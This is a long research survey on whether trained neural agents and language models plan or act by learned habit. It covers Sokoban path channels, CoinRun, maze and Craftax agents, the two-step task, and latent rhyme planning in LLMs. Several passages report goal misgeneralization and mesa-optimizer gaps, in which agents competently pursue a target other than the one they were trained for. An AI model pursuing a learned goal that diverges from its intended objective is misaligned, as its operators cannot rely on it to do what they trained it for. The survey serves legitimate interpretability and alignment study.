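Other weights, which the researchers call plan extension kernels, lengthen these fragments. If a box on b3 goes right, it arrives on c3, so a right arrow on b3 produces another on c3. The same kind of rule works in reverse from the target. The weights therefore encode what a push does, although the designers never supplied this information. The kernels that add turns are weaker than those for straight lines, so the network extends a route straight ahead first and turns mainly when it can go no further.

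Walls add negative values to the path channels, and the extension kernels pass these along a route just as they pass positive ones. A dead end therefore weakens the arrows that led to it, which Taufeeque and colleagues call backtracking. Short-term arrows for different directions on the same square suppress one another until one dominates.

The network then copies the box's route into the channels for the agent's own moves, shifted by one square because the agent must stand behind the box. Other channels pick out the arrow on the agent's current square and spread it across the board for the output stage to read. When the researchers edited these last channels to produce a different move, the agent made that move about 99% of the time.

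### A small level by hand

The single-box level shows how these rules can reject a bad push. The numbers are invented, and the calculation separates steps that the real network carries out together.

Two routes start from the box on b3. One goes right through c3 to d3, and the other goes down to b2. At the same time, a third route grows backward from the target, with right arrows on c1 and then b1. The downward route joins it at b1, because a push down from b2 moves the box there.

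Every arrow starts with a strength of 1, except the right arrow on d3, which stays at −3 because it points into a wall. On each tick, each of the other arrows adds half the strength of the next arrow along its route. The arrow on c1 has no next arrow because it leads to the target.

| Arrow | Start | After one tick | After two ticks |
|---|---|---|---|
| b3 right | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| c3 right | 1 | −0.5 | −2 |
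| d3 right | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| b3 down | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| b2 down | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| b1 right | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| c1 right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After one tick, the two arrows on b3 are still equal because the wall's effect has reached only c3. After two ticks, down has a strength of 2.25 and right has 1.25. Each arrow then loses an amount equal to the other's strength. This leaves down at 1 and right at −1, so the agent pushes the box down.

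If the wall had sent no negative signal and d3 had also started at 1, the two arrows on b3 would have tied at 2.25. Time also matters, because an agent that had to choose after one tick could have pushed the wrong way.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the role of the wall's signal on a 20 by 20 level by making the negative values near a wall positive. The network then planned a route straight through the wall. They also searched 512 levels for cases in which an arrow lost more than half its strength in one step after a neighboring value turned negative. Making that value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term channels. The lower figure is expected because competition between directions also produces negative values in the short-term channels.

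The researchers tested the competition between routes on a level with two equally good ones. After they removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active instead of one suppressing the other.

The network can choose a longer route over a shorter one when the longer one has a stronger signal. The researchers started it with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and one 7, each two squares short of completion. It chose the longer one, whose arrows reached the target with greater strength. Normally the network favors short routes because they connect sooner. The penalty for every step in training also favored short routes, but the path channels do not seem to measure length. The network's criterion for choosing a route therefore differs slightly from its training reward. Hubinger and colleagues worried about this kind of gap in mesa-optimizers.

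### Clearing the network's memory

To find out where the network keeps its plan between moves, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what different channels had carried over from earlier steps. They replaced each channel's values with those the network would compute from the previous board if it started with a blank memory. This left the channel with only the information that the network can work out in one step.

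| Channels cleared | Number | Reduction in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| Path channels chosen at random | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

In the fairest comparison, between the two groups of 37 channels, clearing the path channels did about four times as much damage as clearing the other group. This is strong evidence that the network stores its plan mainly in the channels the researchers had identified.

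The 57.6% figure counts lost levels, not the share of the network's behavior that comes from planning. The two can differ widely because one bad push can lose a level in Sokoban. If clearing the channels made 3% of moves fatal and left the rest unchanged, the agent would survive a 30-move level only 40% of the time (0.97 to the power 30) and lose the other 60%.

The figure can also be too low, because the network can rebuild part of its plan within a step. Losses from clearing different channels can't simply be added together, because many channels hold overlapping information and the contribution of each depends on which others remain. Clearing 37 random path channels causes a 41.3% loss, and clearing the other 22 as well adds only 16.3 percentage points. Learned rules of thumb also feed into the path channels, so clearing the channels removes some of the effects of habit along with the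 plan.

### Larger levels and other networks

If the network has learned a general procedure, the network should be able to solve levels larger than any in training. The original output stage accepts only one board size, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a small probe that reads the next move. The network could then solve many larger levels. It solved a winding level with several long corridors at sizes up to 15 by 15 but failed at 16 by 16, however much thinking time it had. It solved another level, which required backtracking, at 20 by 20 but not at 30 by 30 or 40 by 40.

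The weights suggested why the network failed on larger levels. Arrows weaken as a route gets longer, and training on small boards never required the network to keep them strong over long distances. When the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain and update the network's memory by 1.2, it could solve the winding level up to 25 by 25 and the backtracking level up to 40 by 40, which is 16 times the area of the training boards. Multiplying by 1.4 instead left the network stuck in a loop on the 40 by 40 level, unable to backtrack.

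A simplified calculation shows why the range of useful values is narrow. If each extension keeps 80% of an arrow's strength, only 3.5% remains after 15 squares. Multiplying the 80% by 1.2 raises it to 96%, which leaves 54% after 15 squares. Multiplying it by 1.4 raises it to 112%, so arrows get stronger with distance and a wrong route becomes hard to suppress.

The researchers used their account of the network to find a repair that worked, which is good evidence for the account. The repair also shows that the rules for extending a route apply on a board of any size, although how far a route can reach depends on settings the network learned from its training boards.

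Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of path channels and extension kernels in four more DRCs they trained from different random starting weights. Most of these networks also had clear suppression between directions. The main network had developed this suppression after about 19 million steps, less than 1% of training. Training this architecture on this game therefore seems to produce this solution consistently.

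Other architectures may solve the problem differently. In the 2024 study, a network with no memory between moves also represented future pushes, which a probe could decode with an F1 score of 84.5%. The network built its plan across the layers of a single pass and started again after every move. It performed worse than the DRC on difficult levels, and nobody has traced its method in similar detail.

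### Search or a chain of local rules

Taufeeque and colleagues changed their view of whether the DRC searches. In 2024 they concluded, with low confidence, that it does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. They had found no separate values for competing plans. The thinking time a level needed was also only weakly related to the number of positions a standard search program had to examine.

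Taufeeque and colleagues' later work on the weights found competing routes and a way of choosing between them, and they now describe the network as a mesa-optimizer. But they still qualify the comparison with ordinary search. In a presentation, they refer to "sort of a value function." *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026), the published version, calls the procedure a "planning-like algorithm."

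The doubt is easier to see in an earlier, simpler network. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a network that solves mazes with only one path between any two points, so it never has to compare two workable routes. The network marks dead ends and works inward from them. When every branch it has filled at a junction is a dead end, it marks the junction as a dead end too. A branch with a positive mark passes that mark on instead. The post calls the network "technically a learned optimizer," but one with a very limited range of goals.

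The Sokoban network also works by passing values between neighboring squares. Any search program consists of small steps, so whether these steps count as planning depends on what they accomplish together. The DRC represents possible future pushes, tracks where each would take the box, and lets dead ends and completed routes affect what it does, which meets the definition of planning used here. It also meets the definition of search in a limited way, because it can develop two routes and compare them, but it compares the strengths of arrows where the routes diverge, not the predicted outcomes of two complete plans.

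Learned habits also shape which routes the network develops. It tends to extend them toward boxes and targets within about 10 to 15 squares, and it favors straight lines over turns. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle sometimes changes its plan for no apparent reason. The researchers could not label 21 of the channels, and they do not know what determines when the network switches from one box to another.

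The network plans for each box separately and does not seem to represent how the whole board would look after a plan, which can lead to simple failures. In one level, the agent keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target until time runs out. Each route makes sense for its own box, but a planner that predicted the whole board would detect that the target was already full.

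## Agents that reach goals by learned reflex

Agents that do not plan do badly at Sokoban, but in many other tasks an agent can reach its goal skillfully just by responding to what is in front of it. Such an agent can be hard to distinguish from one that plans. To tell the two apart, researchers have moved the goal after training, looked inside the networks, and run an experiment borrowed from psychology.

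### Running past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on randomly generated levels in which the coin was always at the right end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided the enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

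The researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues something other than what earned it reward. Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path τ:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first explanation is that the path comes from an agent pursuing some reward *R*, and the second is that it comes from a "device," a policy *d* that is not optimized for anything. The weights η are the prior plausibility of each reward or device. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little reward in the new setting and its paths are, on average, more probable under the first explanation than under the second.

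By this definition, an agent has a goal if its behavior is well described as pursuing that goal. A policy of running right and jumping over whatever is in the way would probably qualify, even though it doesn't need to predict consequences. The CoinRun result therefore shows competent pursuit of the wrong target, but it is not evidence of planning.

Training on more varied levels largely corrects which goal agents pursue. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made agents go for it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. But these agents may have learned to approach the coin instead of running right, and approaching the coin can also be a stored response.

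Another game in the study rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. A planner trying to open chests would have left the spare keys, but the agent could have collected them out of habit or because it was planning to collect as many keys as possible.

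### A mouse with two destinations

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the network of another of these agents, a mouse that finds cheese in a maze. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across a picture of the maze. During training, the cheese was always within a 5-by-5 area in the top right corner.

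The researchers moved the cheese and tested the agent on about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner separated at some square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In many of the others, it went to the corner instead. Three distances in the maze predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, so the choice was not random.

One of these distances, the straight line from the fork to the cheese, helped predict the agent's choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps along the route. A planner would go by the number of steps, since the straight-line distance through walls does not affect how long the journey takes. The cheese seems to attract the agent partly because it is close in the picture, which is more like a reflex than planning.

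About halfway through the network, the activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 map of the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels with high values near the cheese and replaced their activity with activity from other mazes. The agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent mainly by encoding the position of the cheese.

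Raising a single value in one channel, out of 32,768 values at that stage, often made the agent go to the corresponding part of the maze. The researchers measured this control as the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step on the way to a chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes, it averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track it. Squares far from the route to the top right corner were harder to target.

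The edits to the Sokoban network changed a planned future move, whereas these changed the cheese's apparent current position. The cheese edits show that the network takes a destination as an input, but not how it finds a route. It must somehow distinguish open routes from dead ends, and it might do so by working inward from the dead ends, as the simpler maze network did. The choice of destination looks like a reflex, but finding the route may still involve some planning.

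### Looking for goals in an open-ended game

Bush, who led the study that decoded plans in a Sokoban agent, looked for something similar in a less restricted game. *Searching for Goals* describes an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft in which players gather resources, make tools, fight monsters and try to survive. The agent, a transformer with about 5 million parameters, receives a record of past observations. It trained for a billion steps without a built-in model of the game.

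Bush tried to find the agent's current goal and replace it. Probes could predict from the agent's internal activations which of several likely goals it was pursuing. But probes that received only the raw observation did equally well, because the surroundings and the agent's inventory usually made it clear what to do next. Adding the probes' directions to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

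Changing the weights worked better. Bush trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps with a different reward, such as one only for killing cows, while discouraging large changes to the weights. Bush then took the weights that had changed most and transplanted them into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the total, was enough for the original agent to match the retrained copy at the new task. The same method produced agents that made torches or built bridges across water.

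Bush concluded that the agent has goal-conditioned reflexes, meaning stored responses that depend on a goal, but no long-range reasoning that someone could direct toward a new goal. Different goals involved different sets of weights, whereas an agent with a general search procedure that took its goal as an input would probably have a common place to insert any goal. Bush thought the transplants probably strengthened responses that particular situations trigger, like the "shards" of shard theory.

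The evidence against long-range reasoning is indirect. The probes on raw observations were so accurate that probes on the agent's activity could hardly do better, even if the agent represented its goals. The probes also looked for goals, not for the future moves that revealed planning in Sokoban. Bush calls the results from the weights inconclusive. The extra training may also have created new responses, so the transplanted weights don't necessarily show where the original agent stored its goals.

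### Habits that imitate plans

Psychologists designed the two-step task to distinguish planning from habit over hundreds of choices, without devaluing a reward. In a simplified version, a person chooses between actions A and B. Action A leads to state *a* 80% of the time and to state *b* otherwise, while B usually leads to *b*. Each state gives a reward with some probability, and these probabilities change from time to time. In the original version, each action led to its more likely state 70% of the time, and the person made a further choice in each state.

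The most informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose a person chooses A, unexpectedly arrives in *b* and gets a reward. A simple model-free learner raises the value of A and tends to repeat it. A model-based learner raises the value of *b* and calculates the values of the actions from the transition probabilities:

$$Q(A)=0.8\,V(a)+0.2\,V(b),\qquad Q(B)=0.2\,V(a)+0.8\,V(b)$$

If both states had a value of 0.5 and the reward raises *V*(*b*) to 0.6, then *Q*(A) is 0.52 and *Q*(B) is 0.58. The model-based learner therefore tends to switch to B, which usually leads to *b*. People typically fall between the two patterns, as *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) notes.

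In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and colleagues gave this task to a small recurrent network. They trained it with a model-free method on many episodes with different reward probabilities, then fixed its weights. The network received its last action and reward as input, so it could still adapt through its internal activity. In eight training runs, its choices followed the model-based pattern. In one network they examined in more detail, the errors in its reward predictions also closely matched those of a model-based learner.

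Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) had already shown in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* that a habit can produce this pattern, which makes it look as if model-free training had produced a planner. Their "reward-as-cue" agent uses how the last trial ended as a cue for its next choice. It chooses A after a reward in *a* or no reward in *b*, and B after a reward in *b* or no reward in *a*. The table shows what each kind of agent tends to do after choosing A.

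| Result of choosing A | Simple model-free | Model-based | Reward-as-cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| State *a*, reward | Repeat A | Repeat A | Repeat A |
| State *b*, reward | Repeat A | Switch to B | Switch to B |
| State *a*, no reward | Switch to B | Switch to B | Switch to B |
| State *b*, no reward | Switch to B | Repeat A | Repeat A |

The last two columns are identical, although the reward-as-cue agent never predicts where an action will lead. It learns four responses by ordinary model-free learning and keeps using them when the reward probabilities change.

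The reward-as-cue agent can be distinguished from a model-based learner over several trials, because only the last trial affects its choice. Earlier trials also affect a model-based learner, with an influence that gradually fades. Wang and colleagues found such an influence in their network, which is evidence against the reward-as-cue strategy. But Akam and colleagues described a "latent-state" agent that shows the same gradual fading. It uses the results of many trials to estimate which state currently gives more reward, then applies a fixed rule: choose A if that state is *a*, and B if it is *b*. This agent earned about as much reward as the model-based one.

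The latent-state agent computes before each choice, but it does so to infer its present situation, not to predict the consequences of its actions. By the definitions used here, its response is still a habit. In an earlier report of the two-step result, *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues suspected that their network might work in a similar way. They cited the warning from Akam and colleagues and suggested that training on more varied tasks might produce something closer to explicit planning.

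Later evidence supports their suspicion. Li and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, trained recurrent networks on the task and compared their choice probabilities with those of different kinds of agent. The networks matched the latent-state agent from trial to trial, but not the model-based agent. More training brought them closer to the latent-state solution. The results are from a conference abstract about separately trained networks, so they do not settle how the 2018 network worked.

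Planning also earns little extra reward in the original task. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, optimized model-free agents earned a reward on 55.8% of trials and optimized model-based agents on 55.7%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found no advantage for planning. Planning does help in the simplified version, where the model-free agent earned a reward on 59.4% of trials and the model-based agent on 64.9%, but the better habits earn more there too.

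One solution is to change which action usually leads to which state. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version of the task in which these pairings occasionally reverse. After a reversal, a fixed rule that chooses an action according to which state is better fails, while a planner can use the new transitions. As with devaluation, a network could store responses to reversals that occurred in training, so the test is much better if it uses new ones.

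### Newer and larger agents

Most of these agents are tiny by current standards, and several are years old. Larger networks with broader training may be better able to plan and more likely to learn how. Newer work finds some of the same failures, though not all of it uses large networks.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 small maze agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colors. Some learned one goal and others learned two in sequence. The researchers then placed each agent in mazes with pairs of objects and recorded which object it reached first. They gave every object a score and modeled the choices as

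$$\Pr(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\operatorname{score}(A)-\operatorname{score}(B))}}$$

Scores fitted to some pairs of objects correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the other pairs. Goals from the first stage of training also continued to influence agents after the second. A fixed strength of attraction to each object would produce such consistent preferences without any prediction of consequences, so they don't show that the agents weigh outcomes.

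Robot models that take camera images and written instructions provide a clearer case of habit. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that when researchers changed the object named in the instruction but left the scene alone, the models almost always carried out the original action on the original object. This is close to a devaluation test in which the network is given the new goal but does not act on it. The result shows that these models had learned to respond to the scene, but it may reflect their training more than the limits of such networks. If a scene always comes with the same instruction in training, a network can learn the task without using the instruction.

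Large models can also use model-free learning. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024), Demircan, Saanum and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B simple tasks in which it had to learn from rewards in its prompt. They found internal features that closely matched temporal-difference errors, the gaps between successive predictions of reward that many model-free methods learn from. By intervening on these features, they showed that the features helped the model compute the values of actions. The model had therefore acquired a way to learn habits in its activations, although it may use other methods on other tasks.

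In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that writes out its reasoning before each move, in small grid worlds. It always succeeded when it needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves went toward the key. They suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games. Like the agent that collected spare keys, it kept using a skill in a setting where it didn't help, but it still usually reached the goal.

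Arghal and colleagues also found some information about future moves in the model's activity before it wrote its reasoning. From this activity, a decoder could predict all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is easy to beat, because routes often continue in the same direction and a rough idea of where the goal lies would help. When the researchers patched in activity from grids with the agent or goal in a different place, the model's choices changed only if they patched every layer at once. These experiments do not establish that the model uses the decoded information to choose its moves.

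## Planning ahead inside language models

A language model writes one token at a time, and most of its training rewards it only for predicting the next one. Yet it can end a line of verse on a word that makes sense and rhymes with the line before. It could improvise by writing a plausible line and looking for a rhyme when it reaches the last word, but by then no rhyming word may fit. It could also plan ahead by picking the rhyming word before it starts the line and choosing the other words to lead up to it.

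A language model generates each token in a separate forward pass, so a plan that spans several words has to carry over from one pass to the next. Transformers allow this because attention heads at later tokens can read the activity at every earlier token. A model could therefore select a word early and retrieve it several tokens later, much as the Sokoban network kept its plan in memory between moves. Researchers call this latent planning because the plan doesn't appear in the text, unlike a plan in written reasoning.

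### The carrot and the rabbit

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published in 2025. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers broke the model's activity into features and traced which ones contributed to the word "rabbit". Much of the important activity was at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. There, features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected to find improvisation, with features for the rhyme and for the subject combining at the last word.

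When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model ended its line with "a powerful habit" instead. The words before the rhyme also changed, and the comparison with "like" disappeared. In the normal run, the "rabbit" features had supported other features that favor phrases such as "like a", so the planned word had influenced the words before it. Steering the planned-word features at other tokens had no such effect on the rhyme.

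The researchers also added features for words that the model had no reason to use. They added "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. After a line about the moon's gentle light, adding "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme but leads naturally to its last word. Other results were clumsier, such as a line about a bot that "tried to be helpful and green".

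This is much better evidence of planning than a successful probe, because the activity at the line break controlled both the last word and the words leading up to it. But it comes from a small number of poems and one closed model. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, their tools may have missed the features, or the model may not have planned ahead.

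The experiment also leaves open how the model chose between "rabbit" and "habit". Both words were active, but nobody has shown that the model predicted how a line ending in each would turn out and kept the better one. Planning in the full sense used so far requires such a prediction. The couplet supports the narrower claim that the model chose a future word early and that this word influenced the ones before it.

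### Forward and backward planning

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use the term "latent planning" only when a model does both forward and backward planning. In forward planning, the model internally represents a later word or concept, and this representation causes the model to produce it. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that fit that later word or concept.

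A sentence that begins "The capital of Texas" can involve forward planning without backward planning. At that point a model may already represent "Austin", and if erasing that representation stops it from writing "Austin" later, that would be forward planning. There is no backward planning because the next word is "is" whatever the capital may be, so "Austin" doesn't affect that choice.

As with the chess networks, a successful probe is not enough to show planning, even forward planning. When a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6, its output is predictable many tokens ahead, but counting by twos requires no plan.

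Hanna and Ameisen also tested a less artificial case, in which models were asked to continue a story with a new animal. Earlier researchers had found that a probe could predict the animal before the model began to write. Hanna and Ameisen repeated this with the four most common animals, and their probe reached F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 on Llama-3 8B. They then replaced all the activity at the last token of the prompt with activity from a prompt that had produced a different animal. In every model they tested, fewer than 10% of the stories switched to the other animal, and most kept the original one.

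The probe had therefore detected information that mostly did not control the output. The models could presumably infer the same animal again from the opening of the original story, which was still available at earlier tokens. They would also have had little need for backward planning, because the surrounding text was so general that a sentence about a "small, curious fox" works equally well with a cat.

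In most text, there may be no specific future word to find inside the model. As a control before turning to poetry in *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had three models continue ordinary text from the Pile, a large collection of documents. They then trained linear probes to predict the token a given number of places ahead. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. Eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better in any layer than guesses based on how common each word is.

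In rhyming couplets, the final word also came about eight tokens after the line break on average, but probes at the line break predicted it far better. The early signal therefore seems to arise from the need to rhyme rather than being always present in a model's activity. However, the control covers only exact tokens, so a model could still represent a subject or a conclusion in advance without having selected any particular word.

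### Information left for later tokens

Researchers started with the simpler question of why activity at one token helps with later tokens at all. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, compared two explanations. In pre-caching, a model computes something because it will help with later tokens, even though it doesn't help predict the next one. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to be useful later as well. For example, a model may represent that a recipe is for bread because this helps it predict the next word, and the same information then makes "oven" easier to predict ten words later.

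Ordinary training encourages both. If ℓ*ⱼ* is the error of the prediction at position *j*, and θ*ᵢ* stands for the weights as the model uses them at position *i*, the training signal is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell=\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ge i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

The terms in which *j* is greater than *i* adjust the computation at one position to improve predictions at later ones. Wu and colleagues removed these terms and called the result myopic training. A myopic model can still use its earlier activity, but training never adjusts that activity to improve predictions of later tokens. The difference in performance between a normal and a myopic model therefore measures how much pre-caching contributes.

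The first experiment used an artificial task in which a calculation has no use at one position but becomes useful several positions later. Normal models learned to do the calculation early, and their error was less than a tenth of the myopic models' error. Transformers can therefore learn to prepare for later tokens when a task requires it.

Natural text required pre-caching much less. A model with GPT-2's 124-million-parameter design had an average error of 3.28 after normal training and 3.40 after myopic training, so the normal model gave the correct token about 13% more probability on average. A model that could not read earlier activity at all had an error of 5.33, so the myopic model kept 94% of the benefit of reading it. Pre-caching became more important in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

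In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found a much larger difference between normal and myopic training in tiny models trained on children's stories. The error was 2.53 after normal training and 3.29 after myopic training. Probes for grammar did about equally well on both kinds of model, so the myopic models had lost something other than simple syntax.

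Rofin and colleagues also examined a trained model, Gemma 2 2B. They erased features one at a time and compared each erasure's effect on the next token with its total effect on later ones. If later tokens are predictable because the model has prepared for them, the features that mainly affect later tokens should be the most useful for predicting further ahead. These features were less useful than the others at every distance tested, up to five tokens. The researchers take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. But the result is an average over many features and ordinary text, so it does not rule out planning on particular tasks.

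How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that on text generated from a formal grammar, a model's computation before it began to write contained information mainly about the next few tokens. On path-finding problems, it contained a good deal of information about much later tokens.

A model can store an intermediate result for later without having chosen anything it will write, so pre-caching alone is not planning. A model that leaves only breadcrumbs may still do some planning. For instance, to predict whether the next token is "a" or "an", it needs to anticipate the noun that follows.

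### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test used the choice between "a" and "an". They gave five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that continues with "an accountant" has to write "an" before the noun. The test used 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, and 105 of them called for "an".

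All the models did well when the right answer was "a". When it was "an", the two smallest models always failed, accuracy among the middle-sized models rose with size, and only the 14-billion-parameter model was right more than 80% of the time. A model that always wrote "a" would score 77% on the whole set without looking ahead, so the overall score is weak evidence of planning.

At the word "is", the researchers found planning features for the coming noun, such as one for accounting. In the largest model, these activated other features that promote "an". When "an" was correct, setting the planning features to zero made it less likely, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely in cases that a model had got wrong. Neither intervention had much effect when "a" was correct, although the models had about as many planning features in those cases.

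This is probably because "a" is far more common than "an" in English, so models write it by default. The default is correct before a consonant whether or not the model has anticipated the noun, so the plan has to override it only for nouns like "accountant". An experimenter who tested only "a" would have concluded that the planning features do nothing. In Leela's forgotten puzzles, look-ahead also conflicted with a learned default, but there the model followed the default.

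Hanna and Ameisen considered two simpler explanations. One is that the feature for "accountant" might promote "an" directly, because the two words so often occur together. To test this, they changed the noun features while holding all other features fixed, which leaves only direct effects. The effects became much weaker, and boosting the noun features hurt as often as it helped. The noun features therefore act largely through the features that promote an article.

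The other possibility is that the model stores "an accountant" as a single unit. This is harder to believe for their second task, which used sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The model has to write "is" because the next word will be "1", and it is unlikely to have memorized a phrase like "is 1". The results were similar to those for "an". The smallest models wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog", so they could do the subtraction but did not use the answer in time to choose the verb.

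The models did worse on a Spanish version of the task, in which they had to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun. None got more than 60% of the "la" cases right, and the researchers found few planning features for this task. The models they examined had no general planning procedure that applied to all three tasks. Planning seems to develop separately for each task, probably sooner for tasks that are common in training.

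In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) asked much smaller models questions with a one-noun answer. They steered the models' activity at the question mark from one noun toward another, for example from "eye" to "heart". All 23 models, the smallest of which had 1 billion parameters, then gave the new answer more often and also wrote the article "an" less often and "a" more often.

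The two findings are compatible. Steering shows that the upcoming noun has some influence on the article, while Hanna and Ameisen asked whether that influence is strong enough to produce the right article without steering. When their middle-sized models failed to produce "an", far fewer planning features were active than when they succeeded.

### Rhymes in open models

The main experiment of Maar and colleagues was about rhyme. Their 23 models came from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, which anyone can download, and had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers chose ten groups of rhyming words and collected 105 first lines for each, using 85 to calculate steering directions and 20 for testing. To steer from one group to another, they added

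$$s=1.5\,(\bar h_{\text{new}}-\bar h_{\text{old}})$$

where each *h̄* is the average activity at the end of lines in that group. They added this at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break. In most models, the second line then ended in the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed at all.

Researchers tested backward planning by deleting the first line of a finished couplet and the last word of the second line, then asking the model to supply that word again. For example, "And stood for years, enduring every" had ended in "trick" to rhyme with "brick". Without the first line, the model has no word to rhyme with. If it still tends to pick a word with the right sound, the rest of the second line must make that word more likely. All the models picked a word with the right sound more often than chance. When a line had been written under steering toward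 a new rhyme, the models recovered that rhyme about as well as they recovered the original rhyme from normal lines.

Maar and colleagues conclude from this evidence that implicit planning is universal, though weaker in small models. But the test doesn't show how far ahead a model plans. One steered line ended "bathed in a golden light", and "golden" alone makes "light" a likely next word. The model could have settled on the phrase only a few words before the end.

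Hanna and Ameisen traced how Qwen-3 models complete couplets and found a process closer to improvisation than to planning. The model starts the second line with little sign of a planned rhyme. Toward the end, features that detect an approaching line ending activate and direct attention back to the end of the first line, where the model retrieves the sound it has to match. In tests on couplets the models had rhymed correctly, suppressing these features cut the success rate to below 20% in all but the smallest model, and strengthening them early in the line made the rhyme come more than two tokens too soon.

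The researchers also replaced the features for one rhyme at the end of the first line with features for another. The larger models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets the researchers' definition of forward planning. The best model's normal rhyming rate was about 60%. The words before the rhyme changed too, but they did not make the new rhyme more likely. When the researchers removed the last word from the original and changed lines, the steered model completed both with the new rhyme equally often.

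In a few couplets, however, a feature for "night" was active in the 14-billion-parameter model before it wrote "in the night". When the researchers activated such features in the middle of ordinary stories, the models sometimes produced whole phrases that suited the word, such as "had a recurring dream". So the largest models may plan short phrases even though they rarely plan whole lines.

Ma and Rui asked where in the text a model keeps information about the coming rhyme. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. In all three families, probes could detect the rhyme at the line break, and the signal was clearest in the largest models. They then used activation patching to test whether the models use this information. For example, they replaced activity from a first line ending in "fright" with activity from the same line ending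 in "fear", and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear". The table shows how often patching every layer at one token changed the rhyme.

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Gemma-3-27B was the only one of the 14 models with a clear effect at the line break. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, the last word of the first line controlled the rhyme until about layer 30 of 62, and after that the line break did. Patching the line break had its largest effect at layer 33, where it changed the rhyme in 63% of cases. Five attention heads carry most of the information from the last word to the line break. Patching only what these heads carry changed the rhyme in 57% of cases, nine tenths of the peak. Patching the top one, two or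 three heads did almost nothing, so testing heads individually would have missed them.

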